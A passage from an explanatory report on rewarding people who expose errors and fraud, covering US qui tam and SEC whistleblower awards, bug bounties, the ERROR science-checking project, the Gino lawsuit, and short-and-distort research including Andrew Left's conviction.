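| Rewards as a share of recoveries | 9% | 2% |

Up to 2024, relators received roughly the shares set by law. The 2025 shares are much lower, probably because relators are paid only after the government collects, and it may never collect on the verdicts under appeal. Before 2025, cases the department declined to join produced only a tenth of all qui tam recoveries. The department presumably joins the strongest cases, but its help must also make a case more likely to succeed.

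Since 1986 rewards have averaged about $546,000 per suit filed, but most relators should expect less because a few very large rewards raise the average. In *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos estimate the expected reward at about $140,000 and argue that it helps make up for lost income. They also found that relators' careers suffered less than earlier studies had suggested. In Dyck and colleagues' sample, by contrast, most of the employees whose names became public said they had suffered for it.

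### Tips to the SEC

When someone reports to the SEC, the agency investigates and brings any case itself, so a whistleblower whose tip it ignores cannot pursue the case alone. If the information is original and leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, the whistleblower receives 10 to 30% of what the SEC collects. Outsiders can qualify too, because the information can come from a person's own analysis as well as inside knowledge.

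If the SEC collects $10 million, the award is between $1 million and $3 million. The whistleblower will probably get the full $3 million, because the SEC starts from 30% when that would be $5 million or less and nothing the whistleblower did counts against the claim. A whistleblower whose case led to sanctions of $900,000 would get nothing. The SEC pays awards from a fund financed by violators' penalties. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a whistleblower who helped staff understand complicated transactions and identified key witnesses, but received no payment because the SEC had not collected anything.

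In the year to September 2026, the SEC made 65 awards worth more than $158 million, up from 48 awards worth about $60 million the year before. In *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, a summary from a law firm that represents whistleblowers, Smoak (2026) still considers the agency less generous than it was when it made very large awards. The SEC awarded nearly $600 million in 2023.

Neither programme pays for exposing a false claim that costs the government no money and breaks no securities law so, for example, much of what an AI company's staff might want to report would not qualify.

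### Do rewards produce more good cases?

Health care allows a simple comparison with other industries because much of its income comes from the government, so its employees can bring qui tam suits. In Dyck and colleagues' sample, employees exposed 41% of the health care frauds revealed by sources outside management, but only 14% of those in other industries. These percentages imply only about 17 health care cases, seven of which employees exposed. Health care also differs from other industries in ways unrelated to rewards. Doctors and nurses, for example, have professional duties to patients.

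Changes in the size of the reward are better evidence. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) studied rulings by federal appeals courts that increased relators' financial incentives. An appeals court's ruling binds only the lower courts in its own region, so incentives changed in some parts of the country and not in others. Larger incentives led to more suits. The government also investigated for longer and joined a larger percentage of the suits, and more of them ended in a settlement.

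These results are also some evidence against the objection that rewards encourage frivolous suits. If the extra suits had been mostly baseless, the government should have joined a smaller percentage of all suits, but it joined a larger one. Dyck and colleagues also found no sign that health care's stronger incentives had produced more frivolous litigation. But some defendants settle weak cases to avoid legal costs, and longer investigations take up government lawyers' time even when the suit has merit.

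Many claims fail. In an earlier working paper with the same main title, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) found that only 30% of the suits in their sample settled, which they saw as a reason to worry about meritless allegations. The other 70% were not necessarily false, since a relator may be right about a fraud but lack the documents to prove it.

The SEC's problem is finding the few valuable tips among the rest. It received about 27,000 tips in the 2025 fiscal year, and two people sent about 12,000 of them, after sending more than 14,000 the year before. The SEC can permanently bar someone who makes three or more frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five people in fiscal 2025. These bars do little to stop frivolous tips from people who never claim an award. The agency also refused awards to 275 people, nearly six times the number who received one, often because its staff had never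 used the person's information.

### Deterrence

Medicare keeps a record of every bill it pays, so researchers can see whether a suit changes what doctors and hospitals charge for. *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (Leder-Luis, 2023) compares spending on treatments at issue in major whistleblower suits with spending on similar treatments. It estimates that suits that brought in $1.9 billion in settlements also saved Medicare nearly $19 billion because providers changed how they billed.

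On those figures, deterrence was worth about ten times as much as the settlements. The ratio would be lower for the average suit, because Leder-Luis studied large, successful ones. Spending may also have fallen partly because providers became afraid to bill for treatment that patients needed. Still, the fall in spending is a much more direct measure of deterrence than estimates of manipulated earnings, which are the main evidence that short selling deters fraud.

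Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, studied the SEC programme, which Congress created in 2010. Some companies were already exposed to whistleblower suits because their shareholders included pension funds of states with their own false claims acts, under which an insider could sue over fraud that had cost the fund money. Berger and Lee used these companies as controls. Among companies for which the threat was new, the likelihood of accounting fraud fell by 12 to 22% compared with the controls.

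According to the University of Chicago's business school, earlier research by Lee found smaller effects. Exposure to state false claims acts reduced the probability of accounting fraud by 7%, and the SEC programme had a similar effect. If 10% of large companies commit fraud in a typical year, a 7% reduction would bring the figure down to 9.3%. Researchers cannot observe hidden fraud directly, so these estimates are less certain than the Medicare savings, but they all suggest that rewarding whistleblowers reduces fraud.

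### Delay, internal reporting and moral motives

A relator's reward grows with the government's loss, which gives the relator a reason to wait. Suppose a fraud costs the government $500,000 a month. Waiting a year adds $6 million to the loss and $18 million to the tripled damages, which adds $3.6 million to the reward of a relator with a 20% share. The main protection against this is that only the first relator to file can claim the reward, so waiting is risky for an employee whose colleagues also know about the fraud, but safer for someone who is the only witness.

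The SEC can also reduce an award for unreasonable delay. It did so eight times in the 2025 fiscal year, when 48 people received awards, so unreasonable delay is fairly common among successful whistleblowers. Some may have waited out of fear rather than in hope of a larger award. The SEC cut four other awards because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it.

Employers object that rewards encourage staff to go straight to the government when telling a manager might have ended the problem sooner. In the 2019 working paper, Dey and colleagues found that half of the relators had reported internally first. Employees were less likely to do so at companies with weaker governance, which were also less likely to investigate a complaint and more likely to retaliate. Some employees therefore seem to skip internal reporting because they expect it to fail. The figures cannot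 show how many would have reported internally without a reward. The SEC does not require internal reporting but may increase an award for it.

Managers may respond to rewards as well. *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes a theoretical model in which a manager discovers a defect and decides whether to tell an employee who could fix it but could also report it to the authorities. With a moderate reward for reporting, the manager still tells the employee. With a very large one, the manager keeps quiet and the defect may remain. The model does not show how often this happens.

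Payment might also weaken people's sense that reporting fraud is the right thing to do, an effect psychologists call crowding out. This would do most damage where a programme advertises rewards but a case does not qualify. The US tax authority, for example, pays only if at least $2 million is in dispute. ASIS International's *Whistleblowing Money v. Motivation* (2018) describes an experiment by Leslie Berger, Stephen Perreault and James Wainberg in which people were less willing to report a fraud too small to earn a reward than the same fraud when no reward programme existed.

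An experiment with imaginary cases may exaggerate how people respond when their own jobs are at risk. The court rulings provide better evidence for frauds large enough to qualify for rewards. In those cases, larger rewards produced more suits, so any loss of moral motivation was evidently smaller than the effect of the money. Small frauds differ because whistleblowers who report frauds below the thresholds take all of the personal risk with no prospect of payment.

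### A suit over images in cancer research

Relators are usually insiders, but Sholto David, a British biologist who looks for manipulated images in scientific papers, won a reward for exposing problems at an institute where he did not work. In 2024 he sued the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston under the False Claims Act. In December 2025 the institute agreed to pay $15 million to settle allegations that it had made false statements about research grants from the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency. David received $2,625,000, or 17.5% of the settlement, according to the Department of Justice's *Dana-Farber Cancer Institute Agrees to Pay $15M to Settle Fraud Allegations*.

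Dana-Farber admitted that its researchers had used money from six grants for work that led to 14 papers with misrepresented or duplicated images and data. Some papers used the same image for different experiments, mice or points in time, and others contained rotated, magnified or stretched images. The institute also admitted that a supervising researcher had not overseen the work properly. Another researcher had won four grants with applications that discussed an earlier paper but did not disclose the problems with its images.

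The government alleged that Dana-Farber violated the False Claims Act by falsely certifying that it was following the terms of its grants, charging them for expenses they did not cover, and obtaining some of them through misleading statements. A misleading image does not by itself violate the Act. The settlement did not decide whether Dana-Farber was liable, so the government's claims remain allegations, except for the facts that Dana-Farber admitted. The Department of Justice gave it credit for cooperating, which included disclosing further allegations the government had not known about.

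The journals' reviewers had accepted all 14 papers. An outsider could find the errors because the evidence was in the published images, whereas normally only people inside a hospital can see that a bill is false. But David could sue under the Act only because the government had paid for the research. Someone who found the same errors in privately funded papers would have had to look elsewhere for a reward, such as an error prize.

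Another obstacle for outside checkers is that the Act generally bars suits over allegations that have already appeared in the news or in federal reports, unless the relator was an original source of the information. A checker who publishes first and sues later may therefore have to argue about who revealed what. Dana-Farber settled, so no court ruled in its case on how much the Act protects people who work from published papers.

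### The constitutional challenge

Defendants have long argued that qui tam suits are unconstitutional because they let private people exercise powers that belong to the president. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida agreed in *Zafirov*, a suit against Florida Medical Associates. The judge ruled that relators act as officers of the United States but are not appointed as the Constitution requires.

The appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida and two neighbouring states, overturned that ruling on 1 September 2026. All three judges held that relators are not officers, according to Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026). They sent two other arguments back to the Florida court: that the Act gives private people executive power that the Constitution reserves for the president, and that it interferes with the president's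 duty to make sure the laws are faithfully executed.

The defendants had until 16 October to ask for a rehearing and until 30 November to petition the Supreme Court, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Four other federal appeals courts have upheld qui tam suits. Relators anywhere in the country can meanwhile continue cases that the government has declined, according to Ropes & Gray's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions* (2026).

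The Supreme Court may still take up the question. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in a 2023 dissent that qui tam suits had long existed in a "constitutional twilight zone", and two other justices said the Court should consider the issue in a suitable case, according to Seyfarth. The Court needs four votes to accept a case. Defendants have raised the same objections in at least two other appeals. One of them concerns the marketing of HIV drugs. A New Jersey jury found for the relators in that case, and the parties argued the appeal in March 2026, according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*.

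A ruling against relators would probably most affect the cases that the government has declined to join, because no government lawyer runs them. Fraud against the government would still be illegal, and Congress could still pay for tips. The SEC programme would be at less risk because the agency brings every case itself.

### Countries that protect whistleblowers without paying them

Many countries forbid employers to punish whistleblowers but do not offer rewards. A 2019 European Union directive requires larger employers to set up reporting channels and bans retaliation, but does not give whistleblowers a share of penalties. Australia also protects corporate whistleblowers without paying them. Opponents of rewards in Australia and Britain object to paying people to do what they ought to do anyway, and doubt that payment would work.

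British financial regulators studied the US programmes and explained in 2014 why they objected to rewarding whistleblowers. They found no evidence that rewards increased the number or quality of reports, and noted that only a few whistleblowers received a reward. They also worried that rewards would encourage malicious reports and entrapment, and that a court might distrust a witness who stood to gain from the verdict.

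The later research weakens their argument about effectiveness, because larger US rewards produced more suits and the government thought a higher percentage of them worth joining. It provides less evidence about witnesses. The same reward might also have different results in a country where the losing side pays the winner's legal costs, because a potential relator there would have more to lose. Britain has since changed course on tax, and in November 2025 its tax authority began offering informants 15 to 30% of the extra tax it collects in cases worth at least £1.5 million.

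## Bounties for errors in software and science

Bug bounties are prizes for finding flaws in software. Unlike a whistleblower, a bug hunter can look up beforehand how much a discovery could earn. Most programmes pay for security flaws, which attackers could use to steal data or take control of a computer.

### From the rules to the payment

A company's bounty rules set out which products people may test, which kinds of flaw count and how much a finder can earn for each. Under Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, almost any security flaw in the browser can qualify, and the finder gets public credit as well as money.

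The rules of a bounty programme often include a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who test the product in good faith. Breaking into a computer system without permission is a crime in many countries, so a bounty hunter who reported a flaw without such a promise might be giving the company evidence of a crime. The promise binds only the company that makes it, so a hunter who strays into another firm's systems can still face a lawsuit.

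A hunter who finds a flaw sends the company a report with the steps that trigger it. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), a study by Google researchers, describes how Google handles these reports. Security engineers triage them, rating each report's quality, the severity of the flaw and the damage it could do. They merge duplicates and pass real problems to the teams responsible for the products. Most reports contain no bug, and worthless ones can overwhelm a programme.

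Reviewers then decide the payment. Google's table gives a maximum for each type of flaw and each class of target, and the reviewers adjust the amount based on how easily an attacker could use the flaw and how good the report is. If several people report the same flaw, a company usually pays only the first. The hunter normally agrees not to publish the details until the company has had time to fix the problem.

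Bounties suit software because outsiders can test it. Anyone can install a browser and attack it on their own computer as often as they like, whereas nobody outside Wirecard could inspect its bank balances. The software company's engineers can also repeat the hunter's steps and watch the attack work, which leaves little room to argue about whether the flaw exists. There is still plenty of room to argue about how serious it is. The company alone decides that, and it saves money by giving the flaw a low severity rating. But if it refuses to pay, hunters may take their next discovery to a broker, who may resell it to people who want to exploit it.

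### Rewards compared with salaries

Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, compared about three years of results from the Chrome and Firefox programmes:

| | Chrome | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Total rewards over about three years | $580,000 | $570,000 |
| Number of bounties | 501 | 190 |
| Average bounty | $1,160 | $3,000 |
| Share of patched flaws that came from the programme | 28% | 24% |
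| Average cost per day | $485 | $658 |

A developer on a browser security team cost about $500 a day, roughly as much as each bug bounty programme. Google paid 371 bounties for flaws in Chrome's stable releases, while its most productive in-house researcher found 263, according to SecurityWeek's *Bug Bounty Programs More Cost-Effective Than Hiring Security Experts*.

This comparison understates the full cost of bounties. The totals include only rewards (190 Firefox bounties at a fixed $3,000 come to $570,000) and leave out the wages of the staff who sorted and reproduced the reports. Companies also pay nothing for searches that fail, so hunters do that work unpaid. Finifter and colleagues found that most people who earned a reward earned only one, and that hunting did not typically pay as well as a full-time job. Some people hunt partly for other reasons. When Akgul and colleagues (2023)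 surveyed bug hunters, learning opportunities ranked alongside money among the most important factors.

The number of flaws found is also a poor measure of how much safer the software became. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) argues that a report's value depends on how likely an attacker was to find the flaw before the company's own staff could find and fix it. A bounty for a flaw that nobody else would have noticed for ten years may improve security very little.

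### Why hunters move on

A bounty programme usually finds the most flaws in its first weeks. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for many organisations. After the initial peak, discoveries fell roughly in proportion to 1 ÷ *t*^0.4, where *t* is the time since launch. At that rate, a programme finds about 40% as many flaws in its tenth week as in its first, and 16% as many in its hundredth.

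Maillart and colleagues explain this by the limits of each hunter, who brings particular skills and habits of thought to a program, finds the flaws that these reveal, and then struggles to find more. Rewards for later discoveries were higher, but not by enough to make up for the falling chance of success. The study calculated the expected payoff by multiplying that chance by the hunter's cumulative reward. The expected payoff at the tenth discovery in one programme was only about a third of the payoff at the first. For hunters who spread their work across several programmes, it rose slightly.

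So hunters moved to new programmes, and in the study's basic estimate, each new programme that opened in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to every existing one. Maillart and colleagues therefore advise companies to recruit new hunters instead of trying to keep the old ones, and to raise rewards temporarily after a major update. Their data end in February 2016, when HackerOne was barely two years old. Some programmes did not fit the pattern; Twitter's, for example, received reports at an almost constant rate.

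Receiving few reports through a bounty programme is weak evidence that a product is secure, because bug hunters may have left for a newer programme.

### What larger rewards buy

Bounties have grown much larger since these studies. Google paid a record $17.1 million to 747 people in 2025, up from $11.8 million to 660 people the year before, according to heise. Chrome accounted for over $3.7 million of the 2025 total, about 19 times its yearly average in Finifter and colleagues' study, and SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* reports individual rewards of $250,000. At one of Google's invitation-only events, held for its cloud services, hunters filed 130 reports and earned $1.6 million, or about $12,300 per report, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. Google now has a separate programme for flaws in its AI products.

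Wang and colleagues used a sudden change in rewards to study how higher payments affect the number of flaws found. In July 2024 Google raised the top reward in its main programme from $31,337 to $101,010 but left the reward for the least sensitive targets unchanged. The number of flaws found rose from about 37 a month to 50. Because the average payment rose by a much larger percentage, they estimate that doubling payments would bring in only about 20% more flaws.

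The effect on the most serious category, flaws in systems with global impact, was far larger. Hunters found six of these in the 18 months before the change and 20 in the six months after it. Experienced hunters shifted to these targets, and a few very productive newcomers joined. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on 26 flaws. Google also launched its cloud programme separately that October, which may explain part of the increase. But two other Google programmes, whose posted rewards had not changed, showed no significant increase.

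A company that runs a bounty can therefore direct the search towards the flaws that would do the most harm. Short selling and the SEC programme direct it less precisely, because a short seller's profit depends on the size of the position and the SEC programme pays nothing below its threshold.

### Paying for errors in science

For decades, the computer scientist Donald Knuth has offered $2.56 to the first person to report each error in his books. Many recipients keep the cheque as a trophy. Few scientists offer anything similar, and errors in published papers are often found by luck.

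In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published a paper that influenced austerity policies in Europe. Three years later, a student trying to reproduce it for a class assignment noticed that a key calculation included only 15 of the 20 countries it should have. The economists admitted the error but stood by their main conclusion, as Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* recounts.

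Ruben Arslan, a German psychologist, wanted the discovery of errors in his papers to depend less on chance, so he invited people to report them through an anonymous form. He received one submission. He then set aside half of a fellowship grant to pay people for reporting errors, as he explains in *Bug Bounty Program*.

In February 2024 Arslan and two psychologists at the University of Bern, Malte Elson and Ian Hussey, started a larger scheme called ERROR (Estimating the Reliability and Robustness of Research). The university gave it 250,000 Swiss francs, or about $289,000, for four years. It selects highly cited papers, mostly in psychology, and pays both sides:

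| Recipient | Reason | Payment in francs |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Checking the paper | Up to 1,000 |
| Reviewer | Bonus for errors, larger for serious ones | Up to 2,500 |
| Authors | Answering questions and sharing data | 250 |
| Authors | Bonus if the reviewer finds no errors or only minor ones | 250 |

Unlike a software bounty, ERROR pays reviewers even if they find no errors. They can therefore examine papers that look sound and still be paid, though they earn more if they find errors.

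The reviewer looks for mistakes in the code, statistics and citations, and for conclusions that the results do not support. A supervisor evaluates the reviewer's report and gives the authors a chance to reply, according to the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP. ERROR then classes errors as minor if they leave the conclusions intact and major if they undermine a core conclusion, with a larger bonus for major errors. The team can recommend anything from a small correction to a retraction. Authors promise in advance to take appropriate action, according to the University of Bern's *ERROR*, but the journal decides whether to retract a paper.

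### What ERROR has found

Authors have to consent, partly because reviewers need data and code that might be available only from the authors. By August 2024, ERROR had selected 134 papers and obtained consent for 17. Most of the other authors did not answer. Some said that the data no longer existed or that they could not legally share it.

The first review appeared in May 2024. Russ Poldrack, a neuroscientist at Stanford, found only minor errors in a 2018 paper by Jan Wessel of the University of Iowa. Wessel then ran a simulation and estimated a 96% chance that his data contained at least one error the review had missed.

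In January 2025 ERROR announced that it had found its first major error, in a 2018 paper by Eric Hehman and colleagues that linked police killings in the US to racial bias in the surrounding region. The reviewer, Will Lowe, found a problem that affected a core conclusion, and ERROR recommended a correction. Posts collected by ERROR (2025) show Hehman discussing the finding openly and other researchers praising his response.

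Elson wrote in *The ERROR project* that the project had published four full reviews by July 2025. It had planned about 100 in four years, but at that pace it would finish about 11. One of the four papers had a major error, but four papers are too few to show how common such errors are. Even if ERROR had chosen the four at random, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 80%. Careful authors are probably more willing to take part, so the rate among papers whose authors refuse may well be higher.

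Reviewers are hard to find as well. They need more technical knowledge than many authors have, and they must have no ties to the authors. The people who qualify are often doctoral students or junior researchers, and a bonus of 2,500 francs is small compensation for the damage that criticising a senior colleague could do to their careers.

A reader of Elson's account suggested that an author could plant a mistake and split the bounty with a friend. ERROR guards against this by not letting authors nominate their own papers or choose their reviewers. The fraud would also pay badly, since the author would have to wait years for the paper to become influential and then damage its reputation for a few thousand francs.

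### Data Colada and the Gino lawsuit

Other people look for errors without the researchers' consent, and usually without pay. Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joseph Simmons, three business school professors, run a blog called Data Colada that investigates suspicious research data. As they recount in *Our (First?) Day In Court* (2024), they found evidence of fabricated data in four studies co-authored by Francesca Gino, a professor at Harvard Business School. They reported their concerns to Harvard and later published their evidence.

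Harvard investigated and concluded that Gino had committed misconduct, which she denies. In August 2023 she sued Harvard, the school's dean and the three bloggers for defamation (Hamid and Yuan, *Embattled by Data Fraud Allegations*). The suit sought $25 million (Byrne, 2024, *Harvard Business School Will Make Its Investigation Report On Francesca Gino Public*).

The bloggers won after 13 months, when Judge Myong Joun dismissed the defamation claims in September 2024, along with a claim that Harvard and the bloggers had conspired against Gino (Poets&Quants, *Judge Dismisses Francesca Gino's Defamation Claims Against Harvard, Data Colada*, 2024). The bloggers then asked him to make Gino pay their legal bills. Joun called her claims "weak" but refused, because the bloggers had not shown that she had sued in bad faith (Poets&Quants, *Francesca Gino Wins A Round In Her Continuing Courtroom Drama*,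 2025).

The judge allowed Gino's breach-of-contract claim against Harvard to proceed, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Judge Dismisses Gino Lawsuit Defamation Charges*. Harvard has since revoked her tenure, and in August 2026 she was arguing that a jury should decide whether Harvard had proved serious misconduct (Ethier, 2026). The trial was due in December 2026, if the case got that far, according to Simonsohn's *Metadata Falsificada* (2026). Harvard's lawyers even subpoenaed Andy King, a researcher who believes he has never met Gino, as he describes in *A new episode in the Francesca Gino case* (2026).

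An unpaid checker who faces any legal risk can expect to lose money, and paying at ERROR's rates would not change that. If exposing suspected fraud carried a 1% chance of a lawsuit that cost $1 million to defend, the expected legal cost would be $10,000, more than three times ERROR's largest bonus.

ERROR's consent rule lowers this risk, since authors who agree to a review have less reason to sue over it. But an author who has invented data can decline, so ERROR is suited to finding honest mistakes. People like the Data Colada team still have to look for fraud, and they bear most of the legal danger.

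### Who gains from a correction

A software company gains when a bounty hunter reports a flaw, because it can fix the problem before an attacker exploits it. A scientist whose paper is wrong may lose a publication and some reputation, and the journal that accepted it looks careless. Other researchers benefit from the correction, but they are unlikely to pay for it because they benefit even if someone else pays. A checker also cannot profit from finding the error by selling the paper short.

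A disputed scientific error also needs a judge, because it often can't be demonstrated the way a software attack can. Two statisticians can examine the same data and disagree about whether an analysis was reasonable. Journals and universities usually decide, and both may be slow to admit a problem. In 2019 a group of researchers told journals they had serious concerns about 172 clinical trials. More than five years later the journals had retracted 22, according to a summary that ERROR shared. Reviews, guidelines and consensus statements had cited the unretracted trials nearly 2,000 times.

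One exception is research funded by government grants, where rewards can be much larger. Sholto David exposed problems in Dana-Farber's papers and received $2.6 million from the resulting settlement, about 900 times ERROR's largest bonus. Soon after the settlement, ERROR said it could not compete with million-dollar rewards for whistleblowers.

Elson wants research funders to pay for checks because they lose money twice when a paper is wrong, first on the original study and then on work that builds on it. If a review cost 3,000 francs and one reviewed paper in 20 contained an error that would have led a funder to waste a 200,000-franc grant, each review would save 10,000 francs on average. If only one paper in 100 did, the average saving would be 2,000 francs, less than the cost of the review. Elson, Hussey and colleagues list estimating the real costs and benefits as one of the project's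 two main goals in *ERЯOR*, but that will take many more than four reviews.

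## How paid checking is abused, and the remedies tried

In a short-and-distort scheme, a trader bets against a company and then spreads misleading claims about it. Suppose the trader sells 100,000 borrowed shares at $50 and publishes an alarming, unfounded article. If the price drops to $46 for two days, the trader can buy the shares back and make $400,000 without having paid for any research. The company may refute the article a week later, but by then the trader has already taken the profit.

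### Attacks under a pen name

In *Short and Distort*, Mitts (2020) looked for this pattern on Seeking Alpha, a website where investors publish articles about companies, often under pen names. He began with 14,730 articles from 2010 to 2017 that recommended short sales. He dropped those that appeared within a week of another article about the same company, and those about companies worth less than $2 billion, whose share prices often react slowly. He then compared 1,720 articles by pseudonymous authors with articles about similar companies by named authors.

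Prices fell by about 1% around publication, whether the articles were pseudonymous or by named authors. After the pseudonymous articles, prices regained nearly a third of that loss between the second and fifth trading days. They did not rebound in this way after the articles by named authors.

Options trading followed a similar pattern. Put options gain value when a share falls, and call options gain value when it rises. The ratio of open puts to calls was about 8% higher for pseudonymous articles than for the other group, and traders had bought the extra puts the day before publication. From the second day, calls became more popular than puts. Mitts infers that people who knew an article was coming bet first on the fall and then on the recovery.

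He estimated the mispricing by revaluing all the shares traded in the first five days at the price on the day after those five. Sellers would have received $20.1 billion more at the later price. The buyers gained that amount, so it is neither the manipulators' profit nor a loss to society as a whole.

A price can also rebound because an honest author made a mistake. Mitts's main evidence against this explanation is that the rebounds and the unusual options trades were concentrated in periods when an author was new or had a record without rebounds. There is no obvious reason why honest mistakes would cluster when an author is most credible. Pseudonymous authors were also more likely to stop publishing once prices no longer reacted to their articles. Mitts acknowledges that he can't prove that the authors themselves were trading, or that any particular author meant to deceive.

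He uses a model of reputation to explain why investors keep falling for such articles. Suppose an honest author's warnings are right 90% of the time and a dishonest author's 50% of the time, and investors think a new author is equally likely to be either. After one wrong warning, the chance that the author is honest falls to

(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 17%

and after a second it falls to 4%. An author who then adopts a new pen name starts again at 50%.

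Carson Block, who runs the short-selling firm Muddy Waters, reanalysed Mitts's data in *Distorting the Shorts* (2022) and disputes almost every part of this study. Only 359 of the 1,720 articles (21%) disclosed a short position, and prices did not rebound after those. Many of the others were ordinary opinion pieces, such as one arguing that shares in the restaurant chain Chipotle were overpriced. Block found that articles published close to earnings announcements accounted for most of the rebound, and that the rebound disappeared when he included companies worth between $1.5 billion and $2 billion. Mitts has replied that some authors may have lied about their positions.

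They also disagree about Mitts's main example. In November 2016 an author called SkyTides accused the medical device maker Insulet of misconduct, and Insulet's shares fell 7% in three days and then recovered. Block points out that comparable companies fell by about 5% on average over the same days. SkyTides had also published a first report two weeks earlier. It showed Block a tax record with a profit of about $1,370 from Insulet options that year.

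Both men have money at stake. Block sells shares short for a living, and Mitts is a paid consultant in disputes over short selling. According to The Japan Times (2022), Mitts contacted a company only weeks after publishing his analysis, when its shares had fallen following an anonymous post. He says he is not opposed to short selling.

Block's objection about company size is serious, because a result that depends on the exact cutoff may be due to chance. Even if Mitts is right, a rebound is poor evidence against any one article, because shares did better in the later days than around publication after 55% of pseudonymous articles and 50% of articles by named authors. His results are also weak evidence about established firms that publish under their own names. Appel and Fos found no such rebound after hedge funds' campaigns.

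### The conviction of Andrew Left

Andrew Left, who published as Citron Research, had a reputation to lose. He appeared often on business television and had made well-known correct calls against the Chinese property company Evergrande and the drug maker Valeant. In July 2024 US prosecutors charged him with 19 counts: one of running a securities fraud scheme, 17 of securities fraud and one of making false statements, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Andrew Left*. They dropped two before the verdict, including the false statements count. On 1 June 2026 a Los Angeles jury convicted him on 13 of the remaining 17, including the scheme, and acquitted him on the other four.

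Prosecutors said that Left made at least $21 million between March 2018 and October 2023 by trading against his own public advice. He built a position, often with options that expired within days, and placed orders in advance to close it at a certain price. He then published a much more extreme target price and closed the position as soon as the market reacted. In *Founder of Citron Research Found Guilty of Scheming to Manipulate Stock Market*, the Department of Justice also accuses him of hiding financial ties to hedge funds.

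One of the trades was a bet that shares in the chip maker Nvidia would rise. In November 2018 Left asked a portfolio manager whether he wanted to "make some fast money" on the stock. Left bought shares, announced that Citron was buying and predicted that the price, then about $144, would reach $165 before it fell to $120. Less than two hours later he sold at about $150, for a profit of at least $960,000.

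Prosecutors argued that the short seller Andrew Left had told half-truths. On their theory, someone who chooses to tell investors about a position or a target price must not leave out a fact that makes the statement misleading, such as a plan to do the opposite within the hour. Left's disclaimer said that he might trade at any time, but prosecutors answered that he knew he would and should have said so. Their case did not depend on showing that his research was untrue, and regulators later pursued some of his targets for fraud, according to Fenwick's *Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era* (2026).

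Left's lawyers argued that he made no false statements in his reports, and that forcing a commentator to reveal trading plans violates the right to free speech. Left testified that he believed everything he published and that no law required him to hold a position for any particular time. Block objects that the half-truth rule comes from a Supreme Court case about companies that sell securities to the public, and that Left owed no such duty to his online followers. Frank Zhang, an accounting professor at Yale, said the verdict would scare short sellers "into silence", according to Bloomberg's *Andrew Left Found Guilty in Case That Spooked Short Sellers* (2026).

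Some of the evidence fits the critics' description poorly. In January 2019 Left shorted the streaming company Roku and called it "uninvestible". Prosecutors say he then claimed to be watching the company "from the side", although he was short and made $700,000 that day. On television he said he had covered only a small part of another position, but he had already closed most of it. A ban on such false statements would not restrict honest researchers. A duty to announce plans to cover would affect many more short sellers, because many activists cover soon after they publish.

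Short sellers have responded to Andrew Left's conviction by changing their disclaimers. Muddy Waters used to say that it intended to begin covering "a substantial majority" of its position after publishing, and has added "possibly all". Kerrisdale Capital told readers to assume that it would buy back many shares immediately, according to Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left's Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print*. This may protect the firms, but if they all print the same warning, readers can't tell which of them will hold their positions for a year and which will close them within an hour.

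Judge Virginia Phillips scheduled sentencing for 31 August 2026. The maximum is 25 years in prison for the scheme and 20 for each of the other counts, though defendants often receive far less. Left's lawyer asked for a mistrial because the jury had filled in an outdated verdict form that still listed the charge of lying to an investigator. Left told Semafor that he would appeal and called the case important for free speech. According to Institutional Investor, some investors were waiting for the result of an appeal before deciding whether to keep funding activist short selling. The verdict increases the legal risk of a campaign and may also reduce the capital available for one.

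### Making the seller wait

In February 2020 twelve law professors, including Mitts, asked the SEC for two new rules. One would require short sellers who disclose a position to update the disclosure when the position or their plans change. The other would make clear that closing the position quickly after publishing can be fraud if the seller did not specifically disclose the plan to do so. Neither rule would set a fixed time that sellers must wait before they could close it.

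A minimum holding period would go further. If short sellers had to keep their positions for, say, 30 days after publishing, they could not profit from a price fall that lasted only two days. The objection is that the rule would also remove much of the money that pays for genuine research, because it stops sellers from limiting their losses.

In the earlier example, a seller borrows 100,000 shares at $50 and spends $300,000 on research and lawyers. Suppose there is a 75% chance that the price falls to $44, and that otherwise it rises and the seller covers at $53. Ignoring the borrowing fee, the seller makes $75,000 on average. A 30-day rule would prevent the seller from covering at $53. If the price went on to $65 in those cases, the seller would lose $225,000 on average.

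Stice-Lawrence, Wong and Zhao (2021) found in *How Can Bad News Increase Price* that share prices initially rose after about 30% of short sellers' public attacks. They think a major cause is short squeezes, in which short sellers rush to buy back shares and push the price up further.

The rule might not bother a well-funded seller much. Targets' shares in Brendel and Ryans' sample kept falling for months on average, so waiting was profitable for anyone who could absorb the losses when a price rose instead. An investigator with little capital would have to buy options as insurance or stop publishing. The professors' disclosure rules would do less damage, because a seller who had announced the plan could still close the position at $53.

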